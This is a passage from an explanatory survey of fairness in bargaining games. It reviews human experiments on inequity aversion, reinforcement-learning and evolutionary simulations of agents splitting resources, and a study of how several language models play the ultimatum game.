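Giving dictators the option to take a dollar halved the proportion who gave money. Inequity aversion can't explain this. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, only dictators with β of at least 1/2 give anything, and they don't want to take, so the proportion of givers should have stayed at 71 percent. It should also have stayed the same if dictators had a favourite split and liked other splits less the further they were from it. Many people in the baseline condition may have given because giving nothing was the meanest option, whereas it seemed moderate when they could also take money.

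Dictators who had earned their money rarely gave, but on average they also took less than those who had received it for free. People may respect others' earnings as well as their own. *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) suggests a similar concern in both splitting games and social dilemmas. Its 200 participants played both games with each player's contribution to the money varied, and their behaviour depended on those contributions.

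In a dictator game run by Jason Dana and colleagues, dictators first decided how to split 10 dollars with a recipient. They could then leave with 9 dollars instead, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned about the game. Eleven of the 40 dictators left, including nine who had planned to give something. They could have kept the same 9 dollars and given the recipient the other dollar. An inequity-averse agent with β below 1 would never leave, because it prefers keeping all 10 dollars to keeping 9. The people who left apparently gave up a dollar to avoid disappointing someone or looking selfish, and a utility function that depends only on payoffs does not include either motive.

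Estimates of β can also depend on a player's role. Blanco and colleagues report that Goeree and Holt estimated β at 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders in seven bargaining games with alternating offers. As a dictator, an agent with a β of 0.66 gives away half, while one with a β of 0.12 keeps everything. A designer therefore can't rely on β from one experiment to predict what people do when their options, their role or the source of the money changes.

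People are more consistent when only the price of giving changes. Andreoni and Miller had the same people play several dictator games, varying how much a gift cost the giver relative to what the recipient gained. Most people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. In *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, Xue and Ohtsubo (2020) tested this result again in two studies in Japan. So people have fairly orderly preferences within one type of game, but those preferences may not carry over to another type.

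### The same people in both kinds of game

If 40 percent of one group split money equally and 40 percent of another group cooperate in a social dilemma, researchers can't tell from those figures whether the people who split equally are also the ones who cooperate. To find out, they have to observe the same people in both games.

Blanco and colleagues ran their experiment with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, none of them economists. They excluded 11 whose answers did not yield clear parameters, leaving 61. Each person played every role in four two-player games, without learning what anyone else had done, and received the payoff from one game drawn at random.

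- The first was an ultimatum game with 20 pounds. Each person's lowest acceptable offer gave the researchers an estimate of α.
- The second was a modified dictator game with 21 choices. In each, the dictator could keep 20 pounds and leave the other player nothing, or choose an equal outcome, which ranged from nothing each to 20 pounds each. Someone who was indifferent between 20/0 and 12 pounds each would have a β of 0.4.
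- The third was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player responds to the first player's move. Both get 14 pounds if they cooperate and 10 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 17 while the cooperator gets 7.
- The last was a public goods game in which each player had 10 pounds, and each pound contributed paid 70 pence to both players.

Under inequity aversion, 0.3 is the lowest β at which a player would return cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma or might contribute to this public good.

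For the group as a whole, the prediction about the public good looks accurate. Twenty people had a β below 0.3, and 17 people contributed nothing. But these were mostly different people. Of the 20 who should have contributed nothing, 13 contributed something, and 10 of the 17 who contributed nothing had a β above 0.3. The same thing happened with ultimatum offers. All 33 people with a β above 1/2 should have offered half, according to the model, but only 18 did. Eleven of the 26 people with a lower β also offered half. (The researchers left out two people who offered more than half.)

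The model did better with the second move in the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the 20 people with a β below 0.3 reciprocated cooperation, compared with 19 of the 41 with a higher β. β therefore helped to predict who would cooperate, though the model predicted that all 41 would.

The correlations between the six decisions show which behaviours go together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

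| | Dictator's choice | Ultimatum offer | Public goods contribution | Cooperating first | Returning cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest acceptable offer** | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| **Dictator's choice** | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| **Ultimatum offer** | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| **Public goods contribution** | | | | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| **Cooperating first** | | | | | 0.43 |

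The five correlations of 0.34 or more are statistically significant at the 1 percent level, and the correlation of 0.24 is significant only at the 10 percent level. People who returned cooperation also tended to choose equal outcomes as dictators, make higher ultimatum offers and contribute more to the public good. The lowest offer that people would accept was almost unrelated to their choices as dictators or their contributions. α and β, which come from the lowest accepted offer and the dictator choices, had a correlation of −0.03. For 23 of the 61 people, β was larger than α, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out.

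Some of the correlations may come from what people expect of others, which would not require a preference for equality. People who would return cooperation may assume that others would too, and therefore cooperate when they move first. People who would reject a low offer may expect others to reject it, and so offer more themselves.

About a third of the participants were consistent across the games in a simple way. Nine offered an equal split, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their endowment. Eleven did none of these things. Blanco and colleagues suggest that both groups have a social norm in mind, such as tit-for-tat, which the first group follows and the second violates.

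Blanco and colleagues explain the weak results for the others by arguing that different games bring out different motives. A dictator's choice reflects a concern about the distribution, because the recipient can't respond. In a public goods game, people also think about whether the other player will contribute and whether they would be returning a kindness. To fit both games, the model would need two values of β, one for when others can respond and one for when they can't. Blanco and colleagues expect parameters from one game to predict behaviour only in games where the same motives dominate, and they note that it is hard to identify those games in advance.

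**Averages.** Fitting a single α and β to everybody's decisions gives α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, close to the averages Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But an agent with these parameters wouldn't behave like most people. It would always cooperate with a cooperator in this prisoner's dilemma, since its β is above 0.3, whereas 62 percent of the participants defected against one. It would also keep the whole sum in an ordinary dictator game, which only about a fifth of Forsythe's dictators did.

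Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about fixed-sum splits. The total is constant in only one of the 21 dictator choices, between a 20/0 split and 10 pounds each, and that choice offers only two options. In it, 56 percent preferred the equal split, compared with the 21 percent who gave half in Forsythe's experiment, where dictators could choose any amount. Having only two options may explain the difference, since Kahneman also found that 76 percent chose an equal split when the only alternative was 18 dollars for themselves and 2 for the other person.

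The other limitation is the small sample. With 61 participants, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.13 and 0.37, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate link between dictator choices and contributions.

Larger studies do find that people who are generous in one game tend to be generous in others. In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand proposed that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a stable willingness to give up something to benefit others, in both dictator games and dilemmas. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) tested this idea with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found positive correlations between cooperative behaviour in different games. These measures also correlated with trust in strangers. In a four-game experiment, the student researchers Brokaw and Garcia (2018) found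 that dictator gifts strongly predicted ultimatum offers. Blanco and colleagues, who used a modified dictator game, had found a correlation of only 0.13.

One game can be a poor substitute for another even when behaviour in the two is positively correlated. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of how personality traits relate to behaviour in six games, including the ultimatum game, the dictator game and several dilemmas. The average correlations between traits and behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. They argue that a trait affects behaviour only if the game allows players to act on it. For example, a tendency to exploit others matters only when a player can exploit someone.

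### Rejecting offers and being generous

Rejecting a low offer does not appear to be related to these generous acts. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence*, compared people's rejections with their behaviour in a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. People who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to give, cooperate, trust or repay trust.

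This finding contradicts the theory of *strong reciprocity*, according to which people return kindness and punish unfairness because of a single preference for fairness. Based on what participants said after the experiments, Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people reject low offers to avoid accepting an inferior status. In that case, a high α in an ultimatum game may reflect a refusal to be pushed around and be no help in predicting how the same person would treat someone weaker.

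In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) recruited adults who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory to play the ultimatum game. If people reject unfair offers for the good of others, these altruists should have rejected more of them than the control group, but they did not.

The motive for rejection also matters for agents. In an *impunity game*, the proposer keeps its share even if the responder says no, so a rejection costs the responder money and widens the gap between them. An inequity-averse agent therefore accepts every positive offer, while an angry or proud one might still refuse. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) compared this game with the ultimatum game while measuring responders' brain activity and facial expressions. Responders rejected far less often in the impunity game,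 which favours social preferences over emotion as the explanation. However, other experiments have found that a sizeable minority reject unfair offers even in the impunity game, and status or anger explains those refusals better than a dislike of inequality.

### Equality against the total

Because returning cooperation serves both equality and the total, experimenters look for other choices, in which the two conflict.

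In Blanco and colleagues' dictator game, 43% of participants preferred an equal outcome of 9 pounds each or less to keeping 20 pounds and leaving the other player nothing. They accepted a smaller total as well as a smaller payoff for themselves, but this could still reflect concern for the worst-off player. Only the choice between 20/0 and nothing for either player isolates a dislike of being ahead, because giving up the 20 pounds helps nobody. Two of the 61 participants gave up the money. Six preferred 20/0 to 20 pounds each, which denied the other player 20 pounds at no gain to themselves.

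Charness and Rabin tested inequity aversion against concern for the total payoff and the worst-off person, as did Engelmann and Strobel in 2004. Blanco and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that when nobody can retaliate, some people want people who are better off than them to have even more. Such people have a negative α, which an ultimatum game can't detect because they accept every offer.

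In Stringhi (2026), equality seems to have mattered more than the total payoff. Students at Bocconi University in Milan played two versions of a trust game, with 32 people in each role in each version. Player A decides whether to stop or continue, and player B decides at the same time whether to share or take if A continues.

| | A stops | A continues, B shares | A continues, B takes |
|---|---|---|---|
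| **Equal version** (A, B) | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 0, 11 |
| **Unequal version** (A, B) | 8, 4 | 16, 8 | 0, 11 |

B gives up 3 euros by sharing in either version, but A gains 8 euros in the equal version and 16 in the unequal one. If B puts a fixed weight w on A's payoff, B shares when w is at least 3/8 in the equal version and at least 3/16 in the unequal one, so B should share more readily when A has more to gain. Guilt about disappointing A also predicts more sharing in the unequal version. Inequity aversion predicts less, because sharing in that version leaves B 8 euros behind A.

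The sharing rate was 44.1 percent in the equal version and 20.3 percent in the unequal one. The gap was already there in the first of eight rounds, so bad experiences during the game did not cause it. Players in A's role expected less sharing in the unequal version, and 14.1 percent of them continued, compared with 34.4 percent in the equal version. The comparison for A is less reliable because the unequal version happened to have many more economics and finance students in that role. The proportion of these students in B's role did not differ significantly between the versions.

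The result supports inequity aversion over guilt and over a fixed w, but it doesn't fit Fehr and Schmidt's version exactly. In the unequal version, B should share only if

β ≥ (3 + 8α)/11.

If α is at least as large as β, as they assume, this requires a β of at least 1, which they rule out. So under their model nobody should have shared, but one in five people did. Those people may have minded being ahead more than being behind, as 23 of Blanco and colleagues' participants did, or cared about the total.

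In Stringhi's game, players cooperated less in the unequal version, even though cooperation was worth more to the pair (24 euros instead of 16). Studies of cooperation that ignore what the agents already have could miss this difference.

### Stakes, strangers and samples

Most of these experiments involve sums of 10 or 20 dollars, pounds or euros. Straub and Murnighan also tried 80 dollars. When responders knew the sum, proposers offered an average of 38 percent of 80 dollars and 41 percent of 10 dollars. The lowest offer responders would accept averaged 22 percent of 80 dollars and 19 percent of 10 dollars. The eightfold increase therefore had little effect, though 80 dollars is still much less than the value of a salary or a commercial contract.

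The players are usually anonymous strangers, but people treat others differently once they know something about them. Avner Ben-Ner and Amit Kramer described the recipient to each dictator and found that people gave an average of 4.91 out of 10 dollars to kin, 3.40 to collaborators, 2.49 to neutral partners and 1.99 to competitors. A β estimated from games between strangers may be too low for agents that work on the same team and too high for agents that represent rival firms.

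Many of the participants are also students. Experiments with older people outside universities have repeatedly found no difference between ultimatum and dictator offers. The gap used to distinguish fairness from fear of rejection may therefore be smaller or absent in much of the population.

Culture especially affects how responders behave. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the same games in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji and with students at Emory University in Atlanta. The villagers were much less willing than the students to reject offers or to pay to punish a third party, and most of them accepted offers of zero. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder accepts zero only if α is zero or negative. An agent with α = 0.91, the value that fitted the British participants, would reject any offer below 32 percent.

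## Simulations of agents that learn or evolve

In a simulation, a programmer can set α and β directly, whereas researchers who study people have to infer them from behaviour. The programmer can then let several agents learn side by side and see what the group ends up doing. Most such simulations use social dilemmas, but some have agents split a fixed sum, sometimes without any built-in preference for fairness.

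### Inequity aversion as a learning signal

Hughes and colleagues added inequity aversion to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network selects the agent's actions. Their five agents move around a grid, see only the squares near them and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, waste builds up in a river, and apples grow in a separate field only while the river is clean enough. An agent gets no reward for cleaning and can't collect apples while cleaning, so the clean river is a public good. *Harvest* resembles the common pasture. An apple has a 5 percent chance of growing back at each step if at least three others remain within two squares, 0.5 percent if only one remains, and no chance if none do. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point of reward to take 50 points away from another agent.

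The Fehr-Schmidt function compares final payoffs, but these agents earn apples at different moments, so whoever has just eaten one is briefly ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore have the agents compare running scores. Agent i's score at step t is

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where rᵢ(t) is its reward at that step. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today, and λ is a further setting that makes old rewards fade faster. The agent learns from

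uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Because the penalty applies at every step, a small β can have a large effect. Suppose γλ is 0.9 and an agent eats one apple while the others eat none. Its lead is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. With β = 0.05, the penalties add up to 0.5 before discounting. The agent therefore behaves roughly as if it had a β of 0.5 in a game with a single set of payoffs, the point at which a dictator becomes willing to share. A β applied at every step is on a different scale from one applied to final payoffs, which is why the 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues chose looked far too low for an equal split when applied to final payoffs.

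The two kinds of aversion helped in different games. In Cleanup, agents averse to being ahead found solutions in which two of the five cleaned consistently and the collective return was high. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because more apples then grow for the others. Aversion to being behind did not help, because fining an agent that is eating apples does not make cleaning more attractive.

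In Harvest, aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others when they picked too fast. Aversion to being ahead brought only a small improvement, because an agent's lead depends on where apples happen to be and doesn't reliably show whether agents are picking too many. Each fine destroyed 51 units of reward, so the collective return rose much less than the number of apples eaten.

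When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. Inequity aversion seems to help by giving agents early feedback. An agent that strips a patch of apples suffers the consequences many steps later and may never connect them with what it did, whereas a penalty for being ahead, or a fine, arrives at once. This advantage doesn't carry over to a fixed-sum split, where taking another unit never harms the agent that takes it, even later.

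Aversion to being ahead makes an agent cooperate only when enough others already do. Suppose that in the short run a defector gets d and a cooperator gets c, with d greater than c. If a share s of a large group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the average by s(d − c). An agent that subtracts b times this lead from its payoff does better by cooperating once s is greater than 1/b. With b = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with this aversion are easy to exploit and that most of the group must share it.

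Their main measure of success was the collective return, which would have been the same for every training method if the agents had been dividing a fixed number of apples. They tested that case separately in Dictate apples, where the left agent can send its uneaten apples to the other room by pressing a button. Selfish agents didn't press it, while agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often, although pressing could only lose them apples. The number of presses doesn't determine the split. With ten apples, an agent that presses after eating five ends with a 5/5 split, and one that presses after eating eight ends with 8/2.

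### When the agents are unequal

In Hughes and colleagues' simulation, all five agents earned the same reward from an apple. *Fairness over Equality* examines cases where agents get different rewards from the same outcome. In its example, A and B play the prisoner's dilemma, but B has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If A cooperates and B defects, A serves three years and B serves five. Comparing raw payoffs makes B look like the victim, although B exploited A.

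The same problem appeared when agents were trained in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where half earned 0.5 per apple and the other half 1.5. Hughes and colleagues' method penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners picked the remaining apples. The orchard lasted longer, so the high earners' sustainability score looked good. A second method penalises an agent for any departure from equal rewards. Under that method, the low earners mainly targeted the high earners with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

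The proposed remedy rescales each agent's running score from 0 to 1, as described earlier, using its lowest and highest scores so far. In the prison example, both prisoners then get 0.67 if they both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The method also gives a stronger social preference to agents with more influence on the environment, and lets each agent estimate the scores of agents it can't see from what its neighbours report. Agents trained this way cooperated more in the unequal versions of Harvest and a coin-collecting game.

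In a fixed-sum split, this remedy can hide the inequality it is meant to correct. Suppose A gets 8 of every 10 units and B gets 2, round after round. Each agent's running score climbs towards its highest value and stays there, so both rescaled scores approach 1 and neither agent detects a gap. B appears to be doing as well as it can because it has never received more than 2 units. The rescaling works in a social dilemma because mutual cooperation is a good outcome within each agent's own range.

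### Agents that learn to make and refuse offers

Steven de Jong and his co-workers trained agents to bargain over a fixed sum using *learning automata*. An automaton keeps a best guess for a number, such as an offer. It tries that guess and a random number near it, then moves towards whichever earned more. Their first experiments used the Fehr-Schmidt function to set the minimum that each agent wanted. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008) reports that up to 100 such agents reached and kept agreements similar to people's in both the ultimatum game and a Nash bargaining game.

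The later experiments removed the fairness function. Pairs of agents played the ultimatum game over 10 units, with roles assigned at random, and each agent used one number as both its offer and the least it would accept. Some agents started with a number near 4.5 and others with one near 0.01. If both of an agent's attempts failed, its program made it offer more as a proposer or accept less as a responder.

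When every agent could learn, offers fell to about 0.01 across the whole population. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to the learning process, since two automata that follow each other's numbers move down more easily than up. They then added fixed agents that always offered 4.5 and rejected anything less. When these made up 30 percent of a population of 200, the average strategy was only 2.64, and 57 percent of offers led to a deal.

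Letting agents change partners made the fixed agents far more influential. A responder that required 4.5 and met a proposer offering 0.5 had a 40 percent chance of breaking off contact, which is the 4-unit gap divided by the 10 units at stake. If it did, it linked to one of that proposer's other partners. With partner changes allowed, the average strategy rose to 4.45 and the success rate to 87 percent.

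De Jong and colleagues call the ultimatum game a social dilemma and treat any strategy shared by the population as a success. Because roles are random, an agent averages 5 units per game whether everyone offers 4.5 or everyone offers 0.01, as long as all offers are accepted. The success rate and the average payoff show whether the agents agree, but only the offers show how they split the money in a single game.

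### Fair offers without a preference for fairness

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, obtained the opposite result with agents that also had no fairness term. They used *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. After every round it updates the entry for the action it took:

new value = (1 − a) · old value + a · (reward + γ · best value in the next situation).

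Two agents played the ultimatum game repeatedly. With the amount to be split scaled to 10 units, each agent could offer 3, 5 or 8 as a proposer and demand at least 3, 5 or 8 as a responder. Each agent kept a separate table for each role and treated the previous round's offer and demand as its current situation. The learning rate a determines how quickly new experience replaces old. Agents chose at random 1% of the time.

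With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, learning went through two phases. In the first, the agents abandoned choices that led to failed deals or poor payoffs. Responders that demanded 8 were usually left with nothing, so they stopped. Proposers then no longer had any reason to offer 8. An offer of 3 to a responder that demanded 5 always failed, so that combination also died out. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every round ended in a deal, and three combinations remained:

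- an offer of 5 to a responder that demanded 5
- an offer of 3 to a responder that would accept 3
- an offer of 5 to a responder that would have accepted 3.

The last of these did not last through the second phase, because the proposer learned that it could offer 3 and still get a deal. Once the proposer was offering 3, the responder sometimes demanded 5 and earned nothing that round. If the proposer then offered 5, both agents kept earning and settled into the even split. Otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 3 and the pair settled there. Most pairs ended at 5.

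A refusal is an investment, and we can work out when it pays. Suppose the low offer is l, the responder refuses it once and the proposer offers 5 ever after. Accepting the low offer for good is worth l/(1 − γ), while refusing is worth 5γ/(1 − γ), since the higher income starts one round later. Refusing is therefore better when γ is greater than l/5. This simple condition fits the results well:

| Low offer | γ needed for a refusal to pay | Even splits at γ = 0.9 |
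|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Nearly all |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | About 80% |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | About half |

With a low offer of 3, the condition requires γ to be above 0.6. Zheng and colleagues found that, with a learning rate of 0.12, even and low offers were about equally common at γ = 0.6, and that low offers prevailed at γ = 0.1. Forgetful agents, which have a high learning rate, also failed to settle on even splits. When γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is above 0.8, the formula from Zheng and colleagues implies that a single refusal is enough to make a proposer stop preferring the low offer, so the agents never develop stable habits.

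When the agents take turns as proposer, each gets 10 units over two rounds whether they split 7/3 or 5/5, so the "fair" split doesn't make the long-run division more equal. But Zheng and colleagues also ran a version with fixed roles, where changing from 7/3 to 5/5 moves 2 units from the proposer to the responder every round. The results were similar, both there and in a ring of 50 agents, each playing with its two neighbours.

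The automata ended up at almost nothing, while the Q-learners mostly reached half. An automaton doesn't remember the previous round or value future ones, and it is programmed to give in after a failure, so it can't use a refusal to change what the other agent does next. A Q-learner can, because its partner's next move depends on the last round.

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that the same settings, a low learning rate and a high γ, also produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents act out of self-interest in both games, but learning to cooperate benefits both players in the dilemma, whereas with a fixed sum the responder gains only what the proposer loses.

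The review describes a second model, in which agents on a two-dimensional grid raise, lower or keep their offers and demands. These agents reached a higher level of fairness than agents that imitated successful neighbours. Both models show that self-interested learning can produce fair offers. They are weaker evidence that people learn fairness this way. Zheng and colleagues note in the review that other learning models may reproduce the same behaviour and that few experiments have tested the underlying principles directly.

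### A reward that makes equal shares a common goal

Designers who want equal shares can reward them directly. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, built the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), in which each agent learns from

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

In this formula, uᵢ is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the group's average, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and ε is a small number (0.1 in the experiments) that prevents division by zero. The numerator rises with the group's total reward, while the denominator grows as the agent's average reward moves away from the group's in either direction.

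If two agents split 10 units, so that ū = 5 and c = 10, each receives a reward of 5 for an even split, 1 for a 7/3 split and about 0.45 for 10/0. Both agents receive the same reward because one is as far above the average as the other is below it. The formula thus turns a game of pure conflict into one of common interest. But under the Fehr-Schmidt function, an agent with β below 1/2 still wants more than its partner.

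Jiang and Lu found it difficult to train a single policy to achieve both equality and a high total reward, so they gave each agent a controller that switches between several policies. One policy collects as much reward as it can, and the others learn varied behaviour, such as staying away from the resource. The controller usually selected the first policy when the agent's reward was below average and one of the others when it was above.

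Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling test is close to a fixed-sum split. Four agents move on a grid of 25 squares, one of which holds a resource. Whoever stands on that square earns 1 per step, and nobody else can enter it. The total reward would be fixed if the square were always occupied, but some time is lost whenever agents change places. They measured inequality by the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the agents' average rewards divided by their mean. It is 0 when all agents have the same average reward.

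| Training method | Resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Group's average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Smallest reward in the group | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| FEN without the controller | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

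Selfish agents used the resource most, but one of them took nearly all of it. Training on the group's average reward, which is equivalent to training on the collective return, still left large differences between the agents' shares. FEN came closest to equal shares, and its resource use was 6 percentage points lower than the selfish agents'.

Jiang and Lu conclude that modelling envy and guilt does not work well for fairness problems, but they tested only Hughes and colleagues' values, α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the formula they print, which compares rewards without smoothing them over time, the agent on the resource gets 0.95 per step and each of the others gets about −1.67. An agent that gives up its place therefore loses about 2.6 per step, compared with 1 for a selfish agent, so envy gives it a stronger reason to stay. A higher β or a lower α might have worked better, and Jiang and Lu note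 that these settings could greatly affect the results.

FEN's advantage was larger in tests where equality also raised the total. In one, ten agents hunted prey and became bigger and faster with each catch. FEN agents caught 830 in total, between 79 and 94 each, while selfish agents caught 791, between 1 and 202 each. In another, five agents made different parts of one product, so the slowest agent determined the output. FEN agents completed 48 products and selfish agents completed 19. These results are weaker evidence about fixed-sum splits, where equality can't increase the total.

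### Populations that evolve

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common. Suppose agents meet at random, demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of 10 units, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. A population can settle on equal demands of 5, or on a mixture in which a third demand 2.5 and two-thirds demand 7.5. Both strategies in the mixture earn 2.5 on average, because agents that demand 7.5 succeed only a third of the time. An agent that demands 5 would earn just 1.67, so it can't spread. On average, half of the resource goes to waste in this mixture.

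Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in 1996 that, under a broad range of conditions, equal division evolves from a larger share of starting populations than the unequal outcomes do. One reason to demand half is that it's a good bet against an unknown partner. If a partner is equally likely to demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10, demanding 5 earns 3.33 on average, while either alternative earns 2.5.

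Agents in Torsell's model inherit preferences and learn what to demand, whereas Skyrms's agents inherit fixed demands. A selfish type cares only about its own units. A fair-minded type subtracts a fraction of the gap between the two payoffs from its own, whichever agent is ahead, so its α equals its β. Each agent plays 50 rounds with the same randomly chosen partner. It begins with random expectations, counts the partner's past demands and chooses the demand that should give it the highest utility in the next round, without needing to know the partner's type. An agent's number of offspring depends only on the units it collects, even if it is fair-minded.

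The following results are averages over 100,000 simulated pairs of each kind, with α = β = 0.25. If a pair always split equally, each agent would collect 250 units.

| Pair | Ended in equal division | Average units over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 82% | 228 each |
| One selfish, one fair-minded | 90% | 223 for the selfish agent, 236 for the fair-minded one |
| Two fair-minded agents | 95% | 234 each |

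The fair-minded type gets a higher payoff than the selfish type against either kind of partner, 236 instead of 228 against a selfish agent and 234 instead of 223 against a fair-minded one. If types with higher payoffs always grow faster, the fair-minded type therefore takes over the population from any starting share above zero.

Fair-minded agents do well against selfish ones by getting more than half. Mixed pairs settled on 7.5 for the fair-minded agent in 7 percent of runs and on 7.5 for the selfish one in 2 percent. A selfish agent that expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5 backs down to 2.5 once it thinks the chance of a 7.5 demand is above 50 percent. A fair-minded agent waits until the chance is above 71 percent, because it dislikes ending up with the smaller share, so its partner is more likely to give in first. A dislike of inequality therefore spreads in this model partly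 because it makes an agent stubborn. Pairs of fair-minded agents do better than selfish pairs because they agree sooner, after about 2.8 rounds instead of 6.1, and so waste less.

The result depends on how the agents learn. In a 2023 model by Kim and Lee, which predicts play from equilibria instead of learning, inequity aversion evolved when players knew each other's type but did not survive when they were uncertain of it. Torsell's selfish agents look only one round ahead, whereas Zheng and colleagues' selfish responders refuse low offers because they value later rounds. Far-sighted selfish agents might therefore be as stubborn as fair-minded ones, which would remove the fair-minded agents' advantage. Even in Torsell's model, that advantage nearly disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6.

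### What breaks a learned split

FEN's designers put equality into the reward, and de Jong and colleagues put it into the example agents in their populations. In the Q-learning and evolutionary models, equal division emerges from self-interest, but the programmer still makes it easier to find by making half one of only three options, giving the players equal power, and leaving both with nothing if they disagree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic model would allow any offer. If responders could also demand 4 or 6, the same incentive to hold out might lead to a different split.

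Unequal power would probably change these results most. For example, the proposer might have its own machine worth 6 units per round. If the responder refused an offer that left the proposer 7, the proposer would still get 6 instead of 0. An even split would give it only 5, less than it gets with no deal, so the responder's refusals could no longer teach it to offer half. None of the simulations of selfish agents described above tests a case like this, although one party often gets more because it has a better alternative to a deal.

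Random events cause a different problem. Hughes and colleagues' agents judge one another by results, so in a game with a lot of luck they can't tell a lucky agent from a greedy one. Among the Q-learners, a responder that demands 5 occasionally accepts 3 by accident. The proposer may then lower its offer, and the pair has to relearn the even split. This is rare when the learning rate is low.

A selfish newcomer is a threat to agents that have only trained with others like themselves. In Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling game, all agents in a group learned from the same reward. If one selfish agent reached the resource first, it could stay there for the whole episode because no other agent could enter its square. Q-learning responders would do little better against a proposer that always offers 3, since refusing can raise the offer only if the proposer learns. De Jong and colleagues' agents had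 a better defence because they could leave a stingy partner and find another.

The same 5/5 split can therefore come from a fairness term, from concern about future rounds or from a sensible guess about a stranger. A simulation can show that one of these causes is enough to produce the split under its own rules, but not which cause operates in people or in another company's agent. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to change the conditions, for example by telling the agents that the current round is the last.

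Learning can also take longer than a real system allows. Zheng and colleagues let each pair of agents play 100 million rounds before measuring the outcome. Two programs that split computing time between them once a second would need more than three years to play that many rounds.

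## Language models playing for a share

The agents in the simulations practised a game, sometimes for millions of rounds, before researchers measured how they split the sum. A language model usually gets one description of the game and answers at once. As with people, researchers have to infer its preferences from its choices. Its training text also probably included accounts of the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, so its answers may simply repeat them.

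### Six models and up to 10,000 dollars

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars to divide. As a responder, the model named the lowest share it would accept. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The other player was either a person or another AI model. Each run started a new conversation. Araujo and Uhlig first ran each prompt 100 times, then reduced this to 50 because the answers varied so little.

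| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Change in offer when the sum is ten times larger | Change in offer when the responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | +0.3 points | +6.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | +5.7 | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | −5.1 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −9.3 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | −5.5 | +6.6 |
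| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −13.2 | +12.9 |

(The changes of +0.3 and −1.8 points are not statistically significant.)

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns of play. In *Spock mode*, named after the logical Star Trek character, a model keeps nearly everything as a proposer and accepts nearly anything as a responder. In *human mode*, it shares fairly evenly and refuses low offers. In *altruistic mode*, it gives away much more than half. GPT-5 mini comes closest to Spock mode, while Llama 3.2 and Mistral are often altruistic. But a model can switch modes when the sum or the players change. When DeepSeek played for itself, its estimated offer to a person stayed at about half whatever the sum, while its offer to another AI fell from 54 percent of $10 to about 6 percent of $10,000.

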